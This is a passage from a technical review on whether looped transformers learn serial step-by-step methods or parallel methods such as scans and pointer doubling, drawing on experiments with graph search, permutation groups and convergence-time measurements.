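| A₅ | n to logarithmic | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The models took more steps per loop when they had fewer loops, and fewer steps per loop when they had more. When retrained with a logarithmic loop budget, they still took a constant number of steps per loop, though a larger one, and did not switch to a parallel scan.

Retraining was also more reliable than training from scratch. With a budget of n, only 8 of 22 models learned A₅ from random initial weights, and most of the others never got past the second position. Once a model had learned to chain the products, all four attempts to retrain it for the tighter budget succeeded. Finding a working procedure therefore seems harder than adjusting its speed.

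Here, a model succeeds if it learns to chain products on longer sequences, even if it doesn't finish every sequence within its loop budget. At length 32, the retrained A₅ models got 61 percent of positions right with the eight loops the new budget provides. Accuracy rose to 76 percent with 12 or 16 loops but fell to 26 percent with 32 loops, so these models work only within a narrow range of loop counts.

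### Does weight sharing make the solution serial?

Zhang and colleagues argue that weight sharing leads training to a serial frontier. Their evidence is that ordinary transformers learn scans on the same kind of task. But their controls measure how well models learn with more or less sharing, which is a different question.

In these controls, every model computes 12 layers, which cycle through G sets of weights. With G = 1 all twelve layers are identical, and with G = 12 the model is an ordinary transformer. One version of the controls keeps the width fixed, so the ordinary model has about ten times as many parameters as the fully shared one. The other keeps the parameter count equal by making models with more sets of weights narrower. Each table entry is the percentage of correct positions at length 64, averaged over three models.

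| Sets of weights (G) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects, equal width | 21 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 26 |
| Four objects, equal parameters | 21 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| A₅, equal width | 10 | 23 | 17 | 25 | 23 | 15 |
| A₅, equal parameters | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the models had equal numbers of parameters, the ordinary model did worst on the four-object group, and every model with three or more sets of weights failed on A₅. Full sharing gave the lowest accuracy on both groups when the models had equal width instead. Zhang and colleagues take the equal-parameter results as evidence that weight sharing is essential for learning A₅, the harder group. But equalising parameters makes the unshared models narrower, and that alone could make A₅'s table of 3,600 products harder to learn.

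The learning rate could also matter, as it did for Sesodia and colleagues' unlooped models. Zhang and colleagues list only one rate for models of this size.

These figures measure accuracy and do not identify the algorithm the models learned. A scan at length 64 takes six rounds, so twelve layers are more than enough to run it. The ordinary models got at most 26 percent of positions right, so they had not learned a scan that works at that length, but they may have learned one that works only at training lengths.

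Zhang and colleagues support their claim about scans by citing Liu and colleagues, who showed that shallow transformers can learn such tasks but explicitly did not claim that the trained networks use the constructions in their proofs. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) provide better support in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They examined the internals of ordinary language models trained on sequences of 100 reorderings of three or five objects. The sequence length the models could solve grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as in a scan. Probing and patching both showed this growth, and neither gave evidence of step-by-step computation. Li and colleagues caution that a scan would have to produce these patterns, but that the patterns don't prove the models use one.

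The contrast between serial looped models and parallel ordinary ones thus comes from comparing different papers. The main models of Li and colleagues had 160 million parameters and were pretrained on text, whereas the looped models had at most 25 million and started from random weights. A stricter test would take models that differ only in weight sharing, train them on the same group, and identify the algorithm each one uses.

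In a further experiment on graph walks, Sesodia and colleagues also trained the outputs of their ordinary 32-layer model after layers 8, 16 and 24. Two of five runs solved the task, and in those two the intermediate nodes became readable gradually, much as in the looped model, rather than only in the last layers. This suggests that weight sharing is not the only cause of a gradual walk, and that training a model to answer at intermediate layers can also produce one.

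### Why does training stop at the minimum speed?

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as showing that training meets the minimum the budget requires and does not exceed it. To explain this pattern, one would have to show that faster solutions exist under the same budget, that training could reach them as easily, and that it still does not produce them. They acknowledge that they did not search for such solutions, and they present the law as an empirical regularity.

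Some of their results suggest that faster solutions exist. Models trained with n loops still solved nearly all of a 64-element sequence when given 2.5 times as many loops as usual, so a model that advances one position per loop would probably also satisfy a budget of 2n. All four models trained with that budget advanced half a position per loop. It is unknown whether training could have found the faster solution as easily.

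The retrained models that slowed from 2.4 to 1.2 seem to offer more direct evidence, because they started with a procedure that was already fast enough. But the faster procedure had a disadvantage under the new budget. At length 32, models trained with logarithmic budgets were 97 percent accurate after 16 loops and only 85 percent after 32. Retraining may have slowed the frontier because a slower frontier kept the answers from decaying, not because slower solutions are preferable in general.

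Another possible reason is that training favours simple updates, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. They propose that parity models stop slowing down at about one position per loop because a slower update would be no simpler. This would explain why models don't do more multiplications per loop than they need to. It explains the speed of 0.5 less well, since a block that takes two loops to do one multiplication is not obviously simpler than a block that takes one. The experiments include no independent measure of simplicity, so they can't settle this.

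The evidence is firmer for the difficulty of learning the group operation. Small models needed about 500 training steps to learn to multiply two reorderings of four objects, and about 4,000 for two elements of A₅. Even 40,000 steps were not enough for all 120 reorderings of five objects. A wider model learned that operation in 6,500 steps, but it never learned to chain the products under the standard curriculum. When Zhang and colleagues first trained it for longer on pairs alone, it learned to chain them in all ten attempts.

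Complexity theory would not predict this difference, because A₅ and the full group of 120 reorderings of five objects are equally hard to parallelise. A serial schedule also does not make learning easier by itself. When Zhang and colleagues revealed one element per loop, which forces the model to work in order, the model learned parity but failed on both reordering groups.

The difficulty of the operation can explain the speed limit on A₅ and the initial failure on the full set of 120 reorderings. It does not explain why models trained on four objects develop a serial frontier, since they learn those products quickly and a scan would fit their budget.

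## Have trained transformers been found to use doubling?

Several experiments have found learned parallel search in ordinary transformers, whose layers each have their own weights. There is much less evidence of it in looped transformers. The clearest case is a simplified model that Yang and colleagues analysed, in which the distance covered triples with every loop. But the architecture causes this tripling, which can happen without any training.

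### A looped block that triples its reach

This is the tripling block described earlier, which determines whether a path joins each pair of nodes in an undirected graph. Its state H starts as a matrix P of averaging weights, which can be read as the probabilities that a random walker stays at a node or moves to one of its neighbours. The (i, j) entry of P^m is the probability that a walker starting at i is at j after m steps, which is positive exactly when j lies within m edges of i.

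Each loop replaces H by (H W Hᵀ) H V and rescales the rows to sum to one. Suppose first that W and V are both the identity matrix, so multiplying by them changes nothing. Since H is symmetric, the loop then computes H·H·H. H goes from P to P³, P⁹ and P²⁷, so the walker makes 1, 3, 9 and then 27 moves.

Training changes W and V, but only in a limited way. Let E be the matrix in which every entry is 1/N, where N is the number of nodes. Multiplying by E replaces each node's value with the average over all nodes, and multiplying by I − E keeps only the differences from that average. Yang and colleagues start training from weights of the form

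W = a(I − E) + bE and V = c(I − E) + dE,

with a, b, c and d positive. They prove that training keeps this form if every relabelling of a training graph is equally likely. Now write the state as H = E + g(P^m − E), which fits the starting state with g = 1 and m = 1. Because EP = PE = E, the cross terms vanish when we cube it:

H³ = E + g³(P^(3m) − E)

Multiplying by W and V scales the two parts separately:

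H³WV = bd·E + ac·g³(P^(3m) − E)

Every row of this matrix sums to bd, so the rescaling divides by bd. With γ = ac/(bd), the new state is

E + γg³(P^(3m) − E).

The number of moves m triples in every loop, whatever the trained values of the four numbers. Those values affect only g, which successively takes the values γ, γ⁴, γ¹³, γ⁴⁰ and so on. If γ is below one, the state drifts toward E, in which all pairs of nodes look equally connected.

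### Why extra loops eventually join everything

In their main illustration, Yang and colleagues train the block with three loops on graphs made of eight separate four-node paths. They then freeze it and test it on two separate 16-node paths. With six loops, it classifies every pair correctly, and they say it fails with fewer or more.

Their formulas give a somewhat wider window than this. The model scores a pair (i, j) by dividing its entry in H by the geometric mean of entries (i, i) and (j, j), and predicts a connection if the score exceeds 0.5. The scores below are for a fully trained block in this example.

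| Loops | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves of the walker | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 | 59,049 | 177,147 |
| Two ends of the same path | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nodes on different paths | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The block should therefore work with five to ten loops. With fewer, it misses connections. Three loops allow 27 moves, more than the 15 edges between the two ends, but a random walker almost never gets from one end to the other in so few moves. With eleven loops, the model wrongly joins the two paths.

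These false connections come from a compromise in training. The training target gives every node in a connected part the same weight, which is 1/4 on a four-node path, but after 27 moves the walker's position is still spread slightly unevenly. Training can reduce the resulting error slightly by shrinking g, which shrinks the uneven part but also mixes in a little of E. In this example, the best value of γ is about 0.999983. The effect is negligible after three loops, when g = γ¹³ is about 0.9998, but after eleven loops the exponent is 88,573 and g is only about 0.22.

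Training with more loops leaves less unevenness to compensate for, so it widens the window. On graphs of 8,192 nodes, Yang and colleagues trained blocks on 13-node paths and then measured the longest path each could solve at its best number of test loops. The limit was 18 nodes with three training loops, 56 with four, and 1,000 with five. With six, the block solved every length they tried, up to 4,096 nodes.

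Harder training graphs did not help. With five training loops, a block trained on 34-node paths solved lengths only up to 56. One trained on 93-node paths solved lengths only up to 32, so it failed even on the paths it had trained on.

### What did training add?

If γ equals one, the state after t loops is P raised to the power 3^t. Nodes in separate parts of the graph then keep a score of zero after every loop, so the number of useful loops has no upper limit. Setting W and V to the identity matrix achieves this without training. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, training at a fixed number of loops moves γ slightly below one, which makes very long runs less reliable.

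They also ran experiments that let all 32,768 entries of the two weight matrices change freely. Before training, blocks that started close to the identity already solved graphs harder than the training graphs. Blocks that started further away, with γ around 0.96, needed training. With a small computing budget, training with four loops worked best. With ten times the budget, blocks trained with four or six loops solved every test graph, but training with eight loops still brought no improvement.

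The tripling makes eight loops hard to train from there because the training signal contains the factor γ^((3^K − 1)/2), where K is the number of training loops. For eight loops the exponent is 3,280, so a starting γ of 0.96 makes the factor smaller than 10⁻⁵⁰.

These results show that a looped block can keep and use a tripling operation over many loops, but not that a looped transformer would discover one. The block has no softmax, feed-forward part or residual connection. Each node's state has room for an entry about every other node, and the block can only multiply the state by itself. A looped transformer that reads a shuffled list of edges has to learn this layout and this operation, including how to gather each node's edges in one place.

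### Connectivity or counting neighbours

Ye and colleagues studied the same task in models whose layers have separate weights, and training made much more difference in these models. They first trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes. The models got every pair of nodes right in nearly all new graphs of the same kind, but in almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains.

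Two layers should be enough for these chains, because the ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart and two layers that each triple the distance reach nine edges. The models had learned a different method that happened to work on random graphs.

Ye and colleagues examined their simplified attention-only model, whose weights are easier to read. After training, each weight matrix was close to a sum of two parts. One part consists of multiples of the identity matrix. It combines information only between nodes that share neighbours, so over several layers it computes powers of the adjacency matrix. The other part consists of constant matrices, which add up information over the whole graph regardless of its edges. This part in effect counts each node's neighbours and predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many. That is a good guess in a typical random graph, but it is wrong for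 two separate cliques, where every node has many neighbours but none in the other clique.

The training graphs determine whether the tripling part or the neighbour-counting part of the model dominates. In a two-layer model, repeated tripling cannot link two connected nodes that are twelve edges apart, so training can raise the score for this pair only by strengthening the neighbour-counting part. Graphs with several separate components weaken that part, because neighbour counting wrongly connects nodes in different components. Ye and colleagues proved that neighbour counting disappears if the weakening effect outweighs the strengthening one, and that connected graphs with a diameter above 3^L, where L is the number of layers, strengthen it.

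They tested this by removing every graph with a diameter above nine from the training data. A standard two-layer transformer trained on the rest handled the two separate chains and did better on two separate cliques. Including a small share of graphs above the diameter limit did no harm, but graphs right at the limit were important. One-layer models, which can cover three edges, learned the general method when training included diameters up to three. With diameters only up to two, they failed on longer chains, and with diameters up to four, they went back to counting neighbours.

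This is good evidence that ordinary transformers can learn to triple the distance covered with each layer. The simplified models were more than 99 percent accurate for pairs up to nine edges apart with two layers and up to 27 with three, and their predictions became unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit of nine, whereas a search that advanced one edge per layer would have stopped at two. The evidence for the standard model is less direct because it rests on which pairs the model gets right, not on a detailed analysis of its weights.

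The input also helps, because each node has its own position in the sequence and the vector there starts as a list of the node's neighbours, as in Yang and colleagues' looped block. In the simplified model, identity weights would be enough to solve the task. Ye and colleagues' deeper models, unlike Yang and colleagues' block, started from random weights, so they had to learn the solution during training.

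### Reachable sets that merge at every node

Earlier experiments found parallel search in models that read graphs as lists of edges. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained transformers with six layers and one attention head per layer. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph without cycles, in random order, followed by a start node and a goal node. The model must name the next node on a path to the goal. If several routes leave the start node, the model must look ahead to find which one leads to the goal. Saparov and colleagues call the number of steps it must look ahead the "lookahead".

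The choice of training graphs also mattered. Randomly generated graphs rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two, and a model trained on them did poorly on longer lookaheads. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a second set of graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple cues, such as a node's number of edges, did not reveal the answer. A model trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on all of their test graphs.

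In six layers, a search that advances one step per layer would get only six steps from the start, or cover twelve in total if it also worked backward from the goal. The researchers proposed that the model instead searches from every node at once. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it, or the set of nodes that can reach it. In each layer, attention copies in the set of a node at the edge of the current set and the two merge, much as in the Ouro construction, so the sets can double their reach in every layer.

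To check this, Saparov and colleagues developed a way to reconstruct the computation for a single prompt:

- They changed each attention weight in the last layer, setting it to zero or to a large value, and kept those whose change clearly lowered the model's confidence in its answer.
- They then worked backward to find the weights in earlier layers on which these depended.
- For each weight they kept, they altered parts of the prompt to find out which nodes' identities or positions influenced it.
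- Finally, they looked for an unbroken chain of merges that carried every node on the route from the first layer to the answer.

They applied this to 2,000 new prompts. Merging explained almost all of them in the trained models and essentially none in a model with random weights. This is stronger evidence than finding attention patterns that match a hypothesis, because the method changes the model's attention and measures the effect.

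The model did not use doubling as efficiently as it could have. Many merges combined sets smaller than the largest ones available at that layer. Saparov and colleagues point out that the model did not need to be more efficient, since it had more layers than the longest lookahead required. This may also explain why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but no longer ones. The looped models of Zhang and colleagues likewise went no faster than their training required, although they used a serial method.

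For each maximum graph size, the researchers trained 14 eight-layer models from different random seeds. The share that learned the task fell as the graphs grew, to almost none on the largest. Making the models bigger did not help. Letting the models write out intermediate steps reduced the number of layers they needed, but they still struggled with large graphs.

### Doubling along a string of letters

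The closest match to textbook pointer doubling comes from Sanford and colleagues' experiments on the string task described earlier. Their construction for this task makes k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. They trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of about 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Each prompt included the number of hops, which varied at random between 0 and 16.

The trained models followed the formula closely. Each additional layer roughly doubled the number of hops they could handle. Three layers handled up to two hops with at most 1 percent error, four layers up to four, five up to eight, and six up to 16.

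Sanford and colleagues then compared each attention head with the positions a walk would visit. In a four-layer model making four hops, heads in the second and third layers attended to the position one hop back. Together, these layers give each position its two-hop result, which the fourth layer used to jump the remaining distance. In the six-layer model making 16 hops, the first layer attended to the preceding letter, and the most distinctive heads in the next five layers attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back. The jumps get longer in later layers, but they do not double exactly as in the theoretical construction, where they would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops.

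These patterns held across ten strings but disappeared when a model failed. The four-layer model got 61 percent of letters wrong on 16-hop questions, and no head beyond its second layer clearly matched any number of hops. The researchers did not intervene on the heads, so the link between the patterns and the answers is only a correlation. But the accuracy figures support the same conclusion, because a model that made one hop per layer could not make 16 hops in six layers.

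One head in the last layer attended 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops back, depending on the number of hops in the question. The same weights can therefore make jumps of different lengths, depending on the state. A looped model that uses doubling would need this ability, because its one block has to make short jumps in early loops and long ones later.

### Parallel search without exact doubling

A model can search in parallel without doubling. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a transformer that finds paths through trees. The model works backward from the goal one edge at a time, while running similar backward searches from several other nodes. It joins the results to cover more edges than a single search could. Each search is serial, so the distance covered grows with the number of parallel searches,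 not exponentially with depth.

The accuracy results of Liu, Ash and colleagues on automata imply that their shallow models cannot be taking one step per layer, but they don't show which shortcut the models use. The best evidence that ordinary transformers learn something like a scan is still Li, Guo and Andreas's work on reorderings of objects.

Mathematical proofs that training finds such methods are still rare. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study depth-first search, which follows one branch of a graph until it reaches a dead end and then backs up. For any k ≥ 3, they construct a k-layer transformer that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead before choosing a branch, which is two edges with three layers and nine with six. Their proof that training succeeds covers only two-layer models, which search without this growing lookahead.

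### Why have looped models learned serial methods instead?

The table compares how many steps the trained models cover per layer. For looped models, it counts the layers in one loop.

| Model | Weights | Steps covered | Layers | Steps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, standard transformer | Separate | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Saparov and colleagues | Separate | 20 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Sanford and colleagues, string task | Separate | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
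| Zhang and colleagues, n/4 loops | Shared | 4 per loop | 2 | 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, about log₂ n loops | Shared | 2 per loop | 2 | 1 |
| Wu and colleagues, regular graph walks | Shared | 1 or 2 per loop | 2 | 0.5 to 1 |

The looped models cover fewer steps per layer, but weight sharing may not be the reason, because the two groups of experiments also differ in several other ways.

Ye and colleagues and Yang and colleagues give the model a list of neighbours for each node, which makes parallel search easy to express. This format cannot be the only reason models learn parallel search, because Saparov and colleagues found it in models that read edges in random order. They also rewrote the edges as English sentences of the form "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and training went much the same way. Researchers have not trained the same looped model on both neighbour lists and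 randomly ordered edges, so the effect of input format on looped models is unknown.

**A state for every node.** Doubling needs partial results at every position, including those that a serial walk has not reached. Having to give an answer at every position, as in the string task, might help a model develop these, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel search. The models of Saparov and colleagues searched from every node although they had to give only one answer. The looped models of Zhang and colleagues had to output a running product at every position and still developed a serial frontier.

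A wider state can hold larger sets of nodes or more pointers. Sanford and colleagues tested this on the string task by doubling both the number of heads and the length of the vectors. The wider models did about as well as narrower ones with one more layer, and each added layer still doubled the number of hops. Adding a layer took fewer parameters than widening the model, since a narrow five-layer model has 1.0 million and a wide four-layer model has 3.2 million. Even the narrow models had vectors longer than the strings, so they may have had room to memorise part of the input. In separate work, Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs a width nearly proportional to the input length to decide graph connectivity.

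The larger blocks that Zhang and colleagues tried in looped models also had more layers, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of width. But a lack of width does not explain the serial solutions very well, because a scan that computes running products needs to store only one group element per position.

**The training examples** are the factor with the best experimental support. Ye et al. and Saparov et al. each changed the training graphs while keeping the architecture the same, and the models switched from using unreliable cues to a search that works on other kinds of graphs. However, both studies compared searching with guessing, not serial search with parallel search.

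The order of the training examples may also matter. Sanford and colleagues mixed all numbers of hops from the start, and Saparov and colleagues mixed all lookaheads. Sesodia, Kohli and Zhang, each with colleagues, trained their looped models on short problems first. Starting with short problems may have favoured serial methods, as noted for running products. Training a looped model on all lengths at once would test this.

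An ordinary transformer with six layers needs a shortcut to make 16 hops if a serial method makes only one hop per layer. In most looped experiments, the model didn't need a shortcut because a steady serial method could finish the task. Even under the logarithmic budget of Zhang and colleagues, a constant speed of four positions per loop would have been enough at the training lengths, and blocks of the same size reached that speed in other runs.

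The exception is A₅, on which the retrained models were too slow for the logarithmic budget and still did not switch to a scan. But these models already had a working serial method, which training only needed to adjust. Neither group trained a looped model from random weights on 16-hop strings with a two-layer block and three loops, which would face the same pressure as Sanford and colleagues' six-layer transformer.

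**Weight sharing could well make doubling harder to learn.** In the methods that ordinary transformers learned, different layers do different things. In the six-layer model on the string task, the first layer looks up the preceding letter, a step the later layers don't need to repeat, and the jumps of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops follow no single rule. A shared block would have to fit this lookup and every kind of jump into the same weights, or learn one rule that works at all distances. The block of Yang and colleagues shows that doubling is still possible with shared weights, at least when the architecture supplies the rule.

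The accuracy comparisons of Zhang and colleagues do not establish whether weight sharing limits a network to one algorithm step at a time, and some evidence from graph neural networks suggests that it does not by itself. These networks usually apply one shared update repeatedly, and researchers often train them to reproduce every intermediate state of a textbook algorithm. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) trained them on the final answers alone and found that they drift toward more parallel strategies. Parallel here means that the network works on many nodes at once, which is not necessarily doubling.

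## How can a serial loop be told from a parallel one?

Packing and doubling can take the same number of loops on any one problem, so the main test is how that number grows as problems get longer. When a problem becomes twice as long, a one-shot shortcut still takes the same number of loops, doubling takes one more, and a serial method takes twice as many, however many steps it packs into each loop.

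| Length of the problem | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot shortcut | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Serial, two steps per loop | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Serial, four steps per loop | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

At length 16, doubling and a serial method with four steps per loop both take four loops. At length 8, doubling takes only one loop fewer than a serial method with two steps per loop. Several trained models have a slow first loop, which could hide that difference. At length 64, doubling takes six loops, while the serial method takes 16 loops with four steps per loop and 32 with two.

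*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) shows that short problems easily fit both patterns. Lam-Muir trained a copy of the 30-million-parameter model that Kohli and colleagues designed for following chains of stored facts, and recorded the loop in which the correct answer first ranked top. The table compares the medians from 340 new questions with the predictions of two simple rules.

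| Hops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loop | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Steady: 2 hops, then 3 more per loop | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Doubling: 2, 4, 8, then 16 hops | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The steady rule fits all ten values, though it has two adjustable speeds. The doubling rule misses only one value, by one loop. At 100 hops, the steady rule predicts 34 loops and the doubling rule predicts seven. The longest chains that Kohli and colleagues' models could solve fit steady progress better than doubling.

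### Measuring when an answer settles

The growth test requires a way to decide when a model has finished. The number of loops it runs is no guide, because the experimenter sets it. Zhang and colleagues instead apply the output layer after every loop and record when the answer stops changing. If y(i, t) is the answer decoded at position i after loop t, and the model runs T loops on an input of length n, the convergence time is

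τ(n, i) = the smallest k for which y(i, t) = y(i, T) at every loop t from k to T.

Suppose the answers decoded at one position over six loops are 7, 3, 5, 3, 3 and 3. The convergence time is 4 because the answer stays at 3 from loop 4 onward, even though 3 first appeared in loop 2. The growth test compares the largest convergence time over all positions across different lengths. For a model that solves v positions per loop, this maximum grows by 1/v loops per additional element.

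Zhang and colleagues count only inputs that the model solves, and they require solved inputs at three or more lengths. This separates how a model finds correct answers from how often it finds them. The test therefore doesn't work for a model that solves only the shortest inputs.

To calibrate the measure, they trained models on coin flips that arrived one per loop. No model can compute the coin's state after the twentieth flip before that flip arrives, so convergence time must grow by one loop per flip, and the measured slope was 1.00.

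The calibration is weaker for parallel methods. Zhang and colleagues write that their shortcut controls gave flat readings, but the controls they report had slopes of 0.39 to 0.41 over the narrow range of lengths they solved. These controls were coin-flip models trained with a fixed budget of 12 loops. A fixed budget can also make a serial method look flat at longer lengths, because the number of loops can't grow past the budget. Zhang and colleagues did not calibrate the measure on a model known to run a scan, which should add about 0.13 loops per element between lengths 8 and 16, compared with 0.5 for a serial method that takes two steps per loop.

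Convergence time can also overestimate how long the computation took, because the logit lens may miss a result that the state already contains. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw conclusions about a model's algorithm only where a causal test supports them.

### Following the damage

In the causal test, an experimenter corrupts one position's state partway through the run and records which answers go wrong. For example, a serial model that computes eight running products, two per loop, has solved positions 1 to 4 after loop 2. If the experimenter then corrupts position 4, the next loop continues from a wrong value, and positions 5 to 8 all come out wrong. Corrupting position 2 instead would not affect these later positions, because the model continues from position 4.

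An associative scan would produce a different pattern. After two rounds, position 4 holds a segment that only position 8 still needs, so corrupting it makes position 8 wrong but leaves positions 5, 6 and 7 correct. Corrupting position 2 makes position 6 wrong.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on two models, and the damage reached only later positions in all 72 combinations of position and loop. This doesn't rule out a scan, where damage would also reach only later positions. The stronger evidence is that damage at earlier positions affected unsolved positions but not solved ones, and that the boundary between the two moved at the speed measured from the decoded answers.

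They also patched the parts of a two-layer block separately. The first layer's attention carried nearly all the damage between positions, over ten times as much as the second layer's attention. This suggests that one attention layer is mostly responsible for moving the frontier forward.

A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may have repaired the change. In three of the models tested, a corrupted product behind the frontier almost always stayed wrong, but a fourth, trained on A₅ with n loops, repaired nearly all such errors. Zhang and colleagues also copied solved products from one input into a run on a second input. A model trained on reorderings of four objects kept at least 97 percent of the copied products, while the A₅ model returned to the second input's answers in 99 percent of cases. Someone who saw only the A₅ model's final answers might wrongly conclude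 that those positions had stored nothing.

A repeating input provides another check. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) trained a one-layer block to track the parity of coin flips, with one loop per flip. On the alternating input 0, 1, 0, 1, the running answer repeats every four flips: even, odd, odd, even. The state at the answer position also cycled through four clusters, one per loop. A table that assigned an answer to each cluster reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly on alternating inputs and was about 93 percent accurate on general 40-flip inputs. Processing one flip per loop would produce this four-step cycle. With doubling, the answer position would hold the parity of the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 flips, which is odd once and then stays even.

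### Why common tests mislead

Researchers often skip a loop to find out whether it matters, or compare successive loops to find out whether they do the same thing. Neither test is informative once a model has settled. Suppose the state reaches a value h* that the block no longer changes:

F(h*) = h*

Once the state has reached h*, it stays there whether the block is run again or a run is skipped. These loops also match perfectly in every comparison, because each applies the same weights to the same state. This is true whether the model reached h* through twenty dependent steps or a single lookup.

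Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 64 small models. All were perfect at their training lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In the 50 models with enough solved examples, skipping one loop never changed a correct answer. Successive loops also looked similar in every model, and no measure of similarity predicted which models would handle longer inputs.

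The skip test has another weakness in models whose loops all apply the same function. Skipping loop 3 of 16 has the same effect as skipping loop 16, because the block runs 15 times either way. The test therefore shows only whether the model can manage with fewer loops. Zhang and colleagues also report a refined version that varies where the skipping starts, and they find that frontier models are unharmed only when it starts after the frontier has finished. This is hard to reconcile with their proof, which defines skipping in a way that should make the starting point irrelevant when all loops apply the same function.

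Similar attention patterns are equally weak evidence of a repeated algorithm. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a looped model's state changes little between loops, its attention patterns must too. In Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama, the state after each layer quickly approached a fixed value, and each layer's attention patterns closely matched across loops. Ouro's state kept drifting, but its attention patterns still looked similar over the first eight loops.

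A looped model can reach its final answer long before its state stops changing. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) analysed cases in which Huginn and Ouro had already reached their final answer but the scores of the candidate answers kept changing. Skipping a loop may therefore change the model's confidence without changing its answer.

### How spare loops inflate the count

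Looped language models often run many more loops after their choice of token has settled. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) measured this in eight models, defining settling in essentially the same way as convergence time. In six of them, 76 to 89 percent of the tokens in generated answers had settled after the first loop. LoopUS, an ordinary language model converted into a looped one, had settled 96 percent by the second loop but ran for 20. Huginn was slower, settling a third of its tokens in the first loop and taking 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to settle 90 percent.

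Some of these models have a built-in component that signals when to stop, but its signal also comes late. It came an average of 16.6 loops after the token had settled in LoopUS, and 3.2 to 4.1 loops after in Ouro. In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), small models for mazes and Sudoku reached their full accuracy within 20 to 35 loops and kept looping after the answer had stopped changing. Counting every loop as a reasoning step would include all these extra loops.

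Olszowiec and colleagues also found that harder mathematics problems barely affected how often the leading token changed from one loop to the next. This doesn't rule out that harder problems need more serial work, because the averages cover every token of a generated answer, and a model can also do more work by writing more tokens. But on plain arithmetic, Huginn's leading token changed more often as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

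Measures based on training can also give too much weight to the last loops. Kaissis and colleagues estimated how strongly training examples influence each loop of a 328-million-parameter chat model. On mathematical word problems, the final loop usually accounted for at least half the influence, whether the model ran two loops or 16, even though accuracy stopped improving after four. They suggest that the model tracks its progress through the loops. Its state may also be converging. If so, the effect of a small early change shrinks with every further loop, and a measure based on these effects favours the last loops regardless of which loops did most of the computation.

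Stopping a model early changes several things at once, although it seems more direct. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, studied a 543-million-parameter mathematics model that makes eight block applications using two different blocks. Its predictions became much worse when they stopped it after one application. Repeating that first application until the model had made all eight reversed 48 percent of this decline. Replacing the repeats with the block's normal later iterations brought no further improvement, and the rest of the recovery came from the second block.

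Dau and colleagues also attributed 26 percent of the loss to the output layer, which had learned to decode only the state after a full run. This problem disappeared in Huginn, which was trained with varying numbers of loops. The same problem affects measurements of convergence time, because decoding the state after loop t is equivalent to stopping there. In a model trained with a fixed number of loops, the answer may be present before the output layer can decode it.

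### Where the partial results are

Even a good readout can miss a parallel algorithm if it examines only one position. On the nine-node path used earlier, a serial walk of eight hops tracks one current node, which advances one node at a time from 2 to 9. Probes trained at the position where the model stores this node can recover the whole walk. With pointer doubling, the pointer at node 1 takes only the values 3, 5 and 9 in successive rounds, so nodes 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 never appear there.

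To find the other partial results, a researcher would have to probe every node's position for the node two, four or eight hops ahead. Sesodia and colleagues probed only the position just before the answer, so it is still unknown how their 16-loop seed with unreadable middle hops computes the answer.

Even at the right position, the result depends on the readout. In the clearest seed of the eight-loop model, the logit lens put at most 10 percent of its probability on nodes the walk had already passed, but a probe could still recover a passed node for about two more loops. At eight hops, the lens followed the walk in only one seed for each loop budget. In the other seeds it showed only the final answer, although probes recovered the intermediate nodes in most of those seeds.

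Ordinary language models show the same gap. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that in additions with three or four numbers, probes recovered running sums and carries from about layer 24, but the logit lens did not until about layer 30.

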